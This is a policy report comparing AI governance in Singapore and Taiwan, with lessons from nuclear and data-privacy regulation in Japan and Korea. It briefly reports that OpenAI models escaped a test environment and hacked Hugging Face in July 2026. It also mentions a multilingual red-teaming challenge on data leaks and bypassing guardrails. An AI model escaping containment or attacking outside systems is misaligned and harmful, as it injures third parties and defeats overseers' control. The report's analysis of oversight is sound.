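AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA and the privacy regulator launched in 2022, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Companies use it to check their systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. A separate starter kit covers applications built on large language models. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced in January that IMDA was also preparing guidelines for testing agents. These tools help companies that want to find faults in their own systems, but they don't show outsiders the results.

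Private testing firms offer a more independent check. Jung Hyun-jung's report on Singapore's testing firms (2026) describes a demonstration at one firm, AIDX. The tester chooses a model and version, then asks it questions about risks such as threatening content, cultural bias and personal data. AIDX has about 10,000 test cases and scores each result from 1 to 5, with low scores for dangerous answers and high scores for appropriate refusals.

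Its founder, Jia Yifan, points out that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe service. For example, a bank might connect a safe chatbot to customer accounts and forget to check who is asking. But a safe service can also be built on an unsafe model, since the bank's chatbot could refuse every question about pathogens while the underlying model answers them for anyone who reaches it another way.

Testing firms, like financial auditors, usually work for the company whose product they test. A firm that reports bad results may lose the next contract. Because Singapore has no general AI law, the company has no general duty to publish those results or send them to IMDA. In May 2026 Teo announced a scheme to accredit testing firms and define good testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* presents the scheme as the first in Asia. It should help buyers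 avoid incompetent testers. It would help more if lenient testers could lose their accreditation and if buyers, such as banks and hospitals, chose the tester and saw the full report.

The state's own testing body is the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), hosted by the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre has a grant of S$50 million (about $40 million) for wider research on trust in technology. The institute works on testing, safer model design, checks on AI-generated content, and policy.

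Because a university hosts the centre, its testers have some distance from officials who want AI companies to invest. IMDA helps fund the centre, though, which limits that distance. *Redefining AI Safety* (2026), an article on IMDA's site, praises the "close interaction between researchers, the regulator, and industry".

One of the institute's more useful projects tests AI applications in languages that American developers may neglect. In its 2026 red-teaming challenge, participants from 14 countries tried to make applications leak data in English and in regional languages. Singapore AISI found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. IMDA warns in *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) that guardrails could be easier for attackers to bypass in some languages. Such testing is valuable even for frontier safety, but a data-leak test can't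 show whether a model would help someone design a weapon.

### What a sector regulator can add

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further than IMDA. On 7 October 2026 it issued final guidelines on AI risk that cover every financial institution and every kind of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks, and firms must manage them from an AI system's development to its retirement, with more effort where the risk is greater.

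These MAS guidelines set "supervisory expectations" rather than legal requirements. Breaking one is not an offence and carries no fine, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky an institution is. A bank with a poor assessment can face closer inspections.

The timetable is slow. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Banks need time to change their systems, but a bank could replace its main model several times before the last part applies. A consortium of 24 financial firms had already helped to write a practical handbook by March 2026, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance.

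CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, banks remain accountable for AI that someone else developed. This is the guidelines' most promising feature for frontier safety, because a bank that has to answer for an American model has a reason to ask its developer for test results. One bank may not have much bargaining power over OpenAI, but all the banks in a major financial centre might if they asked for the same results. However, they would mostly ask about errors, security and customer data, because they have little commercial reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

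MAS also promotes the industry it supervises. Its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, is deputy prime minister and a trade minister. In his keynote at the Singapore FinTech Festival (2026), Gan announced three national AI missions for finance, on fighting financial crime, lending to small firms and making transactions by AI agents safe. MAS has set up an institute to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, according to *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026).

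Yet MAS has restrained a national champion before. In November 2023 it barred DBS, Singapore's largest bank, from acquiring new businesses or making non-essential IT changes for six months, after repeated failures of its digital services. The state holding company Temasek is the bank's largest shareholder. This is good evidence that a body that both regulates and promotes an industry can be strict when it has strong powers. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic AI risk, where a regulator may have to act on a test result that nobody else has noticed. MAS acted after customers who couldn't reach their money had complained loudly.

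### The money and models on the other side

In February 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council to oversee AI programmes in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care. The government will also let businesses deduct 400 percent of their AI spending from taxable income in 2027 and 2028, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year, according to Mayer Brown. At Singapore's 17 percent corporate tax rate, a profitable firm that spends the full amount would save S$34,000 in tax, or about two-thirds of what it spent, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction.

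A small firm is much more likely to notice the extra deduction than a 53-page guide to agents. The government could combine the two by giving the deduction only for products that an accredited firm had tested. This would raise costs for small suppliers, so it would make sense to start with agents that can move money or change medical records.

Singapore has also paid for models of its own. AI Singapore, a national programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. In 2023 the government committed S$70 million to the wider language-model effort. Some recent SEA-LION versions build on Alibaba's Qwen models, which would have disqualified them from Korea's contest. Singapore wants models that understand languages such as Malay and Tamil well, and seems less concerned about who trained the underlying model.

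The Singapore government therefore has little money or prestige at stake in a domestic frontier model, so the conflict of interest that worries Korean critics of MSIT is weaker in Singapore. The government is more concerned that a foreign developer might put its regional office elsewhere.

### Whether Singapore would press a foreign developer

Singapore has no general AI law that requires frontier developers to notify the government of new models or submit them for testing, so officials have to ask. In June 2026 IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for safety and security tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). The agreement followed concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploited them.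 It doesn't give Singapore a right to access, and Microsoft can't grant access to every rival's unreleased models.

Rules for deployers also cannot prevent accidents that happen before a model is deployed. Lee reports that in July 2026, during OpenAI's own testing, its models escaped from a test environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A bank in Singapore could not have prevented this by following IMDA's framework.

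Companies that deploy AI have held back features after their own reviews. Dayos does not let its agent make security changes, and the drug company MSD by default stops agents in other firms' software from acting outside that software. It is harder to find a frontier developer that changed or delayed a model because of a Singaporean test. Developers may have fixed problems without announcing it, and the institute could help settle whether they did by publishing the version it tested, the fault it found and the date of any fix.

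Singapore's response to the Grok episode suggests some caution about confronting foreign companies. Two neighbouring governments blocked Grok, while MDDI answered a question about mandatory safeguards by describing its guidance. Singapore also has more to lose than its neighbours if AI companies come to see it as a difficult place to operate. OpenAI has had an office there since 2024, and Google DeepMind announced a research laboratory in 2025.

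But Singapore has been willing to confront a powerful foreign company over safety. On 12 March 2019 it stopped flights of Boeing's 737 MAX into and out of the country, a day before the United States grounded the plane. The decision also grounded six planes at SilkAir, part of the state-controlled Singapore Airlines group. Officials evidently thought that Singapore's reputation for safety as a major aviation hub mattered more than Boeing's goodwill.

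The aviation regulator had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack today. Two crashes in five months had killed 346 people, so nobody could dismiss the danger as speculative. The regulator also had clear legal power to stop the flights. Singapore can block some online services over illegal content, but no AI law lets IMDA suspend a model that fails a safety test.

A short law could give it that power over the few most capable commercial models and leave the rest to guidance and sector regulators. Strict liability, which Cai raised with MDDI (2026) in May, is another option. It would make companies pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable precautions, so developers with assets in Singapore would have a reason to test more carefully. Neither measure would do much about the openly available models that Teo warned about in October.

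## Taiwan: whether it matters which agency is in charge

Unlike Singapore, Taiwan has a general AI law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, mostly sets out duties for the government and gives companies hardly any. The most disputed clause put the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which funds research, in charge of AI. That choice has mattered less than the dispute over it suggests, because the act gives the NSTC few powers and the main alternative, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), promotes the industry too.

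### What the act requires

The act's official text has only 20 articles. Article 4 gives the government seven principles: sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. Few developers would object to these, partly because none specifies how much testing is enough.

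The Chinese text of Article 5 tells the government to avoid AI applications that harm people's lives, freedom or property, or that damage social order, national security or the environment. Focus Taiwan's English-language report *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) makes this sound more like a ban, stating that AI applications "must not harm people's lives, freedom or property". Under Article 16, sector regulators must restrict or prohibit these applications "in accordance with laws", so a regulator presumably needs a power from some other statute. Health officials already license medical devices and could stop an unsafe diagnostic tool. It is much less clear who could stop a general chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen.

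The act contains no fines, and it sets no penalty for leaving off the warnings it requires on high-risk products. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li, concludes that the act puts no obligations on the private sector and that officials have therefore taken no enforcement action.

The provisions on promotion are more definite. Article 10 directs the government to offer subsidies, investment and tax breaks, and to report on the results every year. Under Article 11, when rules on AI development conflict with other laws, officials should favour new technologies and services, provided they respect the seven principles. MediaLaws' legal analysis, *Taiwan's AI Basic Act*, says the government can use most of these tools at once, while the protections depend on rules that ministries have yet to write. This is mostly right, although subsidies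 also have to wait for a budget.

Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk AI and how victims get compensation, but it exempts research until a developer tests the system in a real environment or offers it as a product. This exemption protects university laboratories from unnecessary paperwork. It might also protect a developer whose model escaped from a closed test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, because the developer never meant to test it in a real environment.

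### How the NSTC came to be in charge

The NSTC wrote the first official draft and published it in July 2024. MODA took over the bill in 2025, according to MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. Chuang and Kuo report in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations* that legislators submitted as many as 14 versions of their own. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that legislators from the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, presented a draft in March 2024, before the NSTC published its own.

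In December 2025 the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party used their combined majority in parliament to name the NSTC as the "competent authority", the body officially responsible for the law. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) objected that basic laws, which set out principles for later legislation, don't traditionally name one. Other critics worried that choosing an authority early would make policy less flexible, and that the new structure would duplicate coordination the cabinet already did.

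The DPP's argument from tradition is not very strong. A principle that no specific agency has to apply is easy to ignore, and a named authority at least gives parliament someone to question. The DPP may also have objected more to the choice of agency than to the break with tradition. PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps* reports that the cabinet's August 2025 draft named MODA as the competent authority. The trade site may have confused the ministry handling the bill with the authority named in it, but if it is right, the government was willing to break with tradition four months earlier.

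The opposition's public case was mainly about speed. *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (TVBS News, 2025) reports that Ko Ju-chun, the KMT legislator who led the effort, stressed the urgent need for a legal framework to deal with the industry's problems. That urgency is a reason to pass a law, but it doesn't explain why the NSTC should be in charge. A better reason to choose the NSTC would be that it knows the researchers and had already drafted a bill. Neither argument has much to do with restraining a dangerous model.

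Both agencies told legislators that some of the bill's provisions were inadvisable, but the opposition kept the disputed clauses. If the clause putting the NSTC in charge was one of them, the agency was given a role it didn't want, which would be a bad sign for how well it will regulate.

### What the choice changes

| Body | Main tasks under the act | How it promotes AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSTC | Runs the strategy committee's office; advises ministries that have to interpret the act where existing law is silent | Funds research and the TAIDE language model |
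| MODA | Classifies risks; provides or recommends testing tools; helps decide which products are high-risk | Supports digital firms and private computing centres |
| Sector regulators | Write rules for their industries; restrict or ban harmful uses | Varies by ministry |
| Strategy committee, under the premier | Coordinates policy and writes national guidelines | Sets the direction for sovereign AI |

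The NSTC can't order a company to do anything under the act. It has a say in how other ministries interpret the act, which could matter in a dispute over an unfamiliar kind of AI, but the sector regulator decides whether to restrict a product. The NSTC and MODA also answer to the same premier, so by choosing one over the other, the opposition still left AI policy with the government it distrusted.

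The choice of agency also did not avoid a conflict of interest. An NSTC official who found a serious fault in TAIDE would be criticising a project the council pays for. A MODA official who wanted strict rules for developers would have to explain them to companies the ministry is asking to invest. The conflict at the NSTC would probably be milder, because a research funder can present a failed test as a finding, while an investor sees only a delay.

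In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier and independent safety evaluations. According to the news site Newtalk, the NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang, responded that continued AI development was still the industry trend and that Taiwan should extend its strength in chips and AI. Su also said the government would set up risk management within two years of the act's passage. One reply to reporters is limited evidence, but it sounds more like what an industry ministry would say than a safety regulator. The split between the agencies could matter more if parliament later gave the competent authority power over frontier models, because that power would go to the NSTC by default.

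### What has happened since January

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess effects on children, human rights and gender | 23 March 2026 | Published 22 March |
| Classify AI risks | First quarter of 2026 (MODA's own target) | Published 7 July |
| Write rules for the government's own use of AI | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Bring other laws and measures into line | January 2028 | Not yet due |

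The government met the first deadline with a day to spare. MODA and other ministries sent questionnaires to experts, according to MODA's *AI Impact Assessment*. Deepfakes ranked among the top three risks in all three reports, the Central News Agency reported in July. MODA presents the human rights assessment as a preliminary stocktaking and leaves specific measures to other ministries.

The risk classification came more than three months after the target that the law firm Baker McKenzie had reported. The delay did not breach the act, which sets no date for the classification, but it leaves regulators less time to finish their own rules before their January 2028 deadline.

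The strategy committee first met on 23 June. Premier Cho Jung-tai set out a plan for sovereign AI built on local data and democratic values, with education, medicine, finance and justice as the showcase fields, according to the Central News Agency. The committee includes local leaders, but the KMT mayors of Taipei and Taichung did not attend, NOWnews reported. The act requires the committee to meet only once a year, plus any emergency meetings.

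### A good list of risks with nobody to apply it to models

The classification is better than one would expect from the act's vague principles. MODA's risk framework lists 20 types of risk, including AI that departs from human intentions and is hard to correct, and "dangerous capabilities" such as deceiving people, acquiring resources or developing new abilities without human direction. The framework also covers cyberattacks and agents that exceed their authority. Its examples of serious harm include a system that helps someone obtain information about controlled dangerous substances.

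Regulators are supposed to list how their industry uses AI, identify the risks, judge how severe each could be, and decide what to do. When judging severity, they must ignore existing laws and technical safeguards, and count a use as high-risk if it could cause serious harm without them. This is better than Korea's Article 32, which leaves open how to treat safeguards. MODA also tells regulators to monitor uncertain cases instead of waiting for confirmed harm, whereas Korea's November framework reserves fast legislation for dangers that have already become real.

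For high risks, regulators can consider approval before launch, outside audits and, as a last resort, a ban. However, the framework does not directly bind private companies, as Tseng and Cheng explain in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, and it excludes military AI. It also asks regulators to weigh what society loses by not adopting AI. This is reasonable for a tool that detects cancer, since patients may die if its adoption is delayed, but an official could use the same instruction to argue against almost any rule.

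A more serious problem is that regulators assess how AI is used in their own industries. The financial regulator can examine a bank's chatbot and the health ministry a hospital's, but neither is responsible for the general-purpose model on which the chatbots run. If that model could help with a biological attack, each might reasonably conclude that the danger was outside its remit. MODA could take responsibility for general-purpose models, since it already deals with the digital industry, but it would then be regulating companies it promotes.

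So far, sector rules are mostly advice. Financial firms have had guidelines since June 2024, which their regulator describes as administrative guidance. In June 2026 the broadcasting regulator advised news organisations to disclose AI-generated content clearly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). By May that year, MODA was discussing its risk checklist with the financial regulator and the ministries of labour, health and education, and hoped they would be the first to use it.

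### The evaluation centre

Taiwan's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the AI Evaluation Center, which belongs to MODA's industry arm, the Administration for Digital Industries. The center develops tests for AI products and works with other ministries on evaluating them. The administration's draft testing guidelines of March 2024 list the National Institute of Cyber Security and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, the state laboratory that TSMC grew out of, as the bodies that did the work. Both have technical expertise.

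But the centre's purpose is largely commercial. The Chambers guide describes it as serving domestic demand for testing and helping compliant Taiwanese products sell abroad. The guide mentions no tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities and no power to demand access to such models. It also gives no staff numbers, so the centre's capacity is hard to judge. Since dangerous capabilities are now an official risk category, MODA could start by having the centre develop a test for them and letting a body outside its industry arm publish the results.

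### Public money, computing and TAIDE

Taiwan's government plans to spend more than NT$130 billion (about $4 billion) over four years on its "ten new AI projects", according to Yam News (2026). That is only slightly more than Korea wants to invest in its frontier AI project alone, but it is meant to cover much more, including software, training, AI use across ordinary industries, and research into areas such as robotics and quantum computing. A separate programme will spend about NT$11.7 billion on AI in schools by 2029.

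Public money won't pay for all the computing Taiwan wants. In April 2026 MODA introduced a scheme in which private companies build, own and operate AI computing centres in return for tax incentives (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects*). MODA could attach safety conditions to the incentives, such as requiring operators to report very large training runs. The government would then know when someone was training a frontier model in Taiwan, information that no provision of the act gives it.

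TAIDE, short for Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, is the NSTC's project to build a Taiwanese language model. One aim of such models is to avoid depending on models from China for Chinese-language text. An early version had 7 billion parameters and was built on Meta's Llama 2, so it was far from the frontier. An investigation by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found that the project team had to gather training text largely on its own. It had only 58 public-sector datasets, of which just two were available in full on the government's open data platform.

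The Control Yuan blamed MODA for neglecting data policy and the cabinet for failing to coordinate. This is the best evidence that the division of work between agencies matters. The NSTC needed text that other ministries held, and MODA was responsible for opening up government data, but nobody made sure that the NSTC got it. Safety testing could fail in the same way if the NSTC, MODA and a sector regulator each expected one of the others to examine a model.

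### Why the act says little about chips

Taiwan contributes to frontier AI mainly by making the processors. The act would not apply to their sale, because it defines AI as a system that produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and a chip on its own produces none of these. An American company can train a dangerous model in Texas on TSMC's chips without coming under the act. Any condition on who may buy the chips would have to come from export controls or sales contracts.

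The chip industry also gives Taiwan's government a different conflict of interest from Korea's. MSIT may be reluctant to delay a particular Korean model, but TSMC profits whichever AI company succeeds, as long as companies keep buying processors. Taiwan's government therefore has little reason to protect any one developer, but a strong reason to dislike a general slowdown. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the cabinet's spokesperson repeated the premier's slogan that computing power is national power. Two weeks earlier, the premier had promised chipmakers land, factory space, talent and reliable electricity, according to the broadcaster SETN.

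### Whether the act can be a model for Asia

In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, Mok and Chu (2026) recommend the act because it puts innovation first, keeps compliance costs low and lets specialised regulators fill in the details under a central authority. They also think it will strengthen foreign confidence in Taiwan as a supplier. Chu is secretary-general of the foundation that joined KMT legislators in presenting their 2024 draft, so the praise is not entirely independent, though Mok and Chu acknowledge that the act is weak on digital rights.

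Local critics are harsher about that weakness. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights called the act "a castle in the air without stairs", and the Judicial Reform Foundation complained that it grants citizens no rights, MediaLaws reports. Both commented before MODA published its risk framework, which adds a few of the practical steps the act lacked.

The argument about foreign confidence is the least convincing, because Nvidia buys from TSMC for the quality of its manufacturing and would do so without an AI law. Mok and Chu also suggest that Japan might be the first country to follow Taiwan, mistakenly writing that it had yet to legislate. Japan had passed its own soft law seven months before Taiwan did, and is now partly abandoning that approach by planning to add penalties.

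The case for following Taiwan is stronger for countries that have few AI developers and mainly want to use AI well. Without creating a large new agency, they could adopt MODA's list of risks and its rule that regulators disregard safeguards when judging how severe a risk is. They should also make one body responsible for general-purpose models, with the power to see test results and stop a release. Taiwan gave neither agency this role, although its parliament argued at length about which one to put in charge.

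## What happened when one government promoted and policed the same industry

The AI laws in these countries are too new to show whether a ministry will restrain an industry it promotes, but the regulation of nuclear power and personal data has a longer record. In Japan, one ministry promoted and policed nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster. Korea made a separate commission responsible for nuclear safety in 2011 and had a nuclear scandal the next year. In the case closest to AI, Korea's independent privacy regulator fined SK Telecom in August 2025, the same month MSIT picked the company for its national AI model contest.

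### Fukushima and the agency inside METI

From 2001 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulation and promotion during their careers. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

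Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission on the Fukushima nuclear disaster under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and interviewed 1,167 people. In July 2012 it called the regulators' independence "a mockery" and concluded that the disaster was "manmade", blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

This inquiry and the other official investigations found several specific warnings, some of them quite precise. These findings are more significant than the conclusion that someone should have listened, which inquiries nearly always reach after a disaster.

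| Year | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A plant might lose all electric power for a long time | The Nuclear Safety Commission told companies they needn't prepare for this, and asked them to write the justification |
| 2006 | A tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut all power at Fukushima Daiichi | NISA knew TEPCO had no protection against this but gave it no specific instructions |
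| 2006–2008 | American officials briefed NISA on emergency measures that US plants had adopted after the attacks of September 2001 | NISA didn't pass them on to the companies |
| 2008 | TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, at a plant built 10 metres above the sea | TEPCO asked for more research, and gave NISA the figure four days before the disaster |
| 2009 | A seismologist reminded a NISA panel that a huge tsunami had struck the region in the year 869 | NISA did not require new defences |

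The parliamentary commission thought the American measures might have prevented the accident. It blamed the inaction mostly on what companies and officials both stood to lose. A stricter rule could force reactors to close for repairs. It would also imply that reactors the government had already approved were unsafe, which would help residents suing to shut them down. NISA also knew less than the companies did, and it relied on voluntary measures for severe accidents. MSIT could face a similar problem if a model it had already praised and funded later did badly in a test.

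The first warning in the table is evidence against blaming METI alone. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a formally independent body that was supposed to check the ministry's work, still asked the companies to supply its reasons.

NISA could be strict once a problem was public. In 2002, after the public learned that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, NISA ordered the company to keep one reactor shut for a year. But an inspector had reported the falsification to the ministry two years earlier, and officials had told TEPCO who he was, which probably discouraged others from reporting problems.

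It is also uncertain whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the meltdowns. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight buildings. The dissent seems more convincing as a guide to regulation, because a good regulator wouldn't rely on a sea wall alone. In either case, NISA never issued an order, and the court was deciding whether one would have worked.

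### What the new regulator has done

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The NRA's standards took effect in July 2013. Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster, and about 15 of them had restarted by early 2026.

The NRA has been willing to act against powerful companies. In 2020 it enforced a deadline for anti-terrorism facilities at the Sendai plant, where a reactor had to shut down because its facilities were late. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after finding that intrusion detectors were broken and an employee had entered the control room with a colleague's pass. The ban prevented any restart for more than two and a half years. In November 2024 the NRA formally refused a restart for the first time, at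 Tsuruga, because the owner couldn't rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

Most of the NRA's first staff came from NISA, so better people can't explain all of the change. Independence may not explain all of it either, because Parliament also made severe-accident measures compulsory and let the regulator apply new standards to old reactors, and the public was much less forgiving after Fukushima. With the same powers and the same angry public, NISA might have become stricter too, though it would still have shared a minister with the people promoting restarts.

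Caution can also do harm. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after the shutdowns caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014, because people heated their homes less. Nearly all the reactors had stopped before the NRA opened, so it isn't responsible for most of this harm, but its slow reviews prolonged the shutdowns.

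METI still has some influence. In 2023 parliament moved the rule on how long reactors may operate into a law that METI administers, allowing reactors to run beyond 60 years. The NRA accepted the change by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who voted against it, objected that it was not scientifically necessary. The NRA's staff had discussed the change privately with METI officials beforehand. The NRA still decides whether each old reactor is safe, but METI, which promotes nuclear power, helped shape the change.

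### Korea's forged certificates

Korea's science ministry, a predecessor of MSIT, used to regulate reactors while funding nuclear research. In October 2011 the government gave the regulatory job to a new Nuclear Safety and Security Commission.

Its first test came within four months, in February 2012, when the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance. A worker's mistake had cut the outside supply, and a backup generator failed to start. Managers hid the blackout for a month. It came out after a Busan city councillor overheard people discussing it in a restaurant.

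That November, the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, revealed that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates covering thousands of parts, and two reactors shut down while workers replaced the parts. In May 2013 an anonymous informant told the commission that someone had faked safety tests on control cables. These cables carry signals to safety equipment during an accident, so faking their tests was much more serious than forging a certificate for a fuse. By October prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former head of the operator.

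Some of the forgeries dated from 2003, so the new commission didn't cause them. When it learned about the cables, it halted two running reactors and kept two others offline just before summer, when Korea was already short of electricity. A ministry responsible for the electricity supply might have been more inclined to delay.

The commission's weakness was that it trusted the paperwork. The laboratory that faked the cable tests worked for the cable maker, and the engineering company that should have checked the results belonged to the same state power group as the plant operator. An independent AI regulator that received safety reports under Article 32 would have much the same weakness unless it could run some of the tests itself. It would also need informants, because three of the worst problems at Japanese and Korean plants came to light through an inspector, a councillor's chance conversation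 and an anonymous tip.

### The fine on SK Telecom

Personal data is a better comparison in one respect, because it involves the same companies. SK Telecom disclosed in April 2025 that attackers had stolen customers' SIM data, which identifies a phone to the network. The privacy regulator, PIPC, put the number of affected users at 23,244,649, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025). On 27 August, PIPC decided to fine SK Telecom 134.791 billion won (about $97 million).

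Asia Business Daily reports that SK Telecom had neglected encryption, antivirus software and security updates, and that its privacy officer had little authority. PIPC also found that the company had told customers too late. Claims Journal's *Korea's Cyber Regulator Slaps Hefty Fine on SK Telecom* (2025) mentions lapses going back to 2022. PIPC therefore imposed a large penalty for basic failures on a company that another part of the government had just chosen as a potential AI champion.

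MSIT was also willing to act against SK Telecom. In May 2025 the ministry told the company to stop signing up new customers until it had enough replacement SIM cards. In July it concluded that customers could leave without paying cancellation charges. These measures probably hurt the company more than many fines would have. But for reporting the attack late, MSIT could fine the company at most 30 million won, the same maximum as in the Korean AI Basic Act. The law PIPC enforces allowed fines of up to 3 percent of revenue. The enormous difference between the two fines therefore had more to do with the limits parliament had set than with either agency's willingness to punish the company.

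| Penalty | Amount in won | Multiple of the AI act's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Coupang (2026) | 423 billion | 14,100 |
| SK Telecom (2025) | 134.8 billion | 4,500 |
| Google and Meta together (2022) | 100 billion | 3,300 |
| KT (2026) | 54 billion | 1,800 |
| Maximum under the Korean AI Basic Act | 30 million | 1 |

Reports differ on how much Coupang, an online retailer, was fined. The table's figure comes from The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026), while Kim Ki-chan and Park Soo-hyung's comparison of the fines (2026) gives 624.7 billion won.

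SK Telecom's fine was about 1.4 percent of the relevant sales, according to Park Joon-ho's analysis of the KT fine (2026). At that rate, a company fined 30 million won would have sales of about 2.1 billion won, or roughly $1.5 million. No company of that size could pay for a training run that Article 32 covers.

Basing fines on revenue also lets a regulator impose a serious fine when a big company has been careless but the damage happens to be small. KT's breach affected only 16,647 confirmed users, so KT paid more than 500 times as much per user as SK Telecom did. This is useful for AI because, with catastrophic risks, a regulator most needs to punish carelessness when it has done little damage.

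### The appeal, and what PIPC couldn't find out

On 19 January 2026, a day before the deadline, SK Telecom sued to overturn the fine, as Jenny Lee (2026) reports in *SK Telecom launches court bid to scrap South Korea's record fine*. According to Communications Today, the company was expected to argue that it had spent 1.2 trillion won on compensation and reform, that nobody had confirmed any financial losses from the leak, and that Google and Meta had been punished less severely. PIPC's chair, Song Kyung-hee, rejected the idea that a company must have profited from a leak before the state can fine it, according to a news report among the exhibits of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

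At the first hearing, SK Telecom objected that an experiment with cloned SIM cards didn't reflect how people really use their phones, according to Cho So-hyun's September 2026 court report. No ruling had been reported by early December. The company could win on a fairly narrow point, as it did in July 2026, when a court cancelled a separate fine of 16.8 billion won for exaggerating its 5G speeds but agreed that the advertisements were unlawful. According to Seo Hyo-bin's report on that ruling, the competition regulator had miscounted how long the advertisements ran and may now calculate a new fine. A similar ruling on the privacy fine would make the punishment slower and less certain, but it wouldn't prove that PIPC was wrong to act.

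The KT case is more useful for judging whether independence matters. Criminals connected illegal base stations to KT's network and used them to charge 368 customers about 240 million won. In a related malware investigation, a joint team led by MSIT had reported no additional leak of personal data. PIPC continued investigating and found one, according to Ahn Se-jun's account of what an official told reporters at the July 2026 briefing. This is a good reason to have a second agency investigate, though it doesn't prove that MSIT went easy on KT, because PIPC had more time and specialises in personal data.

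But PIPC also found that KT had deleted logs and submitted false material. It had to refer the matter to the police because its own investigations depend on companies' cooperation, which it can't compel. The government is introducing separate fines for hiding evidence and rewards for informants, but neither will apply to past conduct. An AI law needs both at least as much, because when a company deletes the results of a dangerous-capability test, there may be no victims to complain.

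It is too early to tell whether the fines have changed behaviour. In August 2026, PIPC sanctioned SK Telecom again, fining it and two other companies a total of 12.95 billion won for poor access controls and other failures, according to Kang Sung-jeon's report (2026). Those failures may predate the earlier fines. A month later, SK Telecom told PIPC that it would invest 700 billion won in data protection over five years, Ahn reports.

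### What carries over to AI

The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is that a reactor can't operate without the regulator's approval. At Tsuruga, the owner had to show that the ground was safe, and its failure to do so was enough to keep the reactor shut. Article 32 requires no such approval, so officials have to find a failure before they can order anything. Moving their powers from MSIT to an independent commission would still leave the burden of proof on the regulator.

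Reactors are also few, large and impossible to copy. This is partly true of the computing centres that can train a frontier model, so a government could require approval for a very large training run or for the release of the resulting model. It would have to decide much faster than the NRA, which spent nine years on the Tsuruga application, because a model would be obsolete long before such a review ended. But if models could be released automatically once a short deadline passed, a slow or understaffed agency would end up approving models it hadn't examined. It would be better to set a short deadline, hire enough testers to meet it, and allow no release until they finish.

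Data leaks are different because regulators can usually count the victims afterwards, which makes fines easier to justify. But PIPC still acted only after the data had leaked. The prospect of losses didn't make SK Telecom careful either. It spent nearly nine times the fine on compensation and reform, all of which it could have saved by protecting its servers. An AI developer would bear a much smaller share of the harm from a pandemic, so it has even less reason to prepare.

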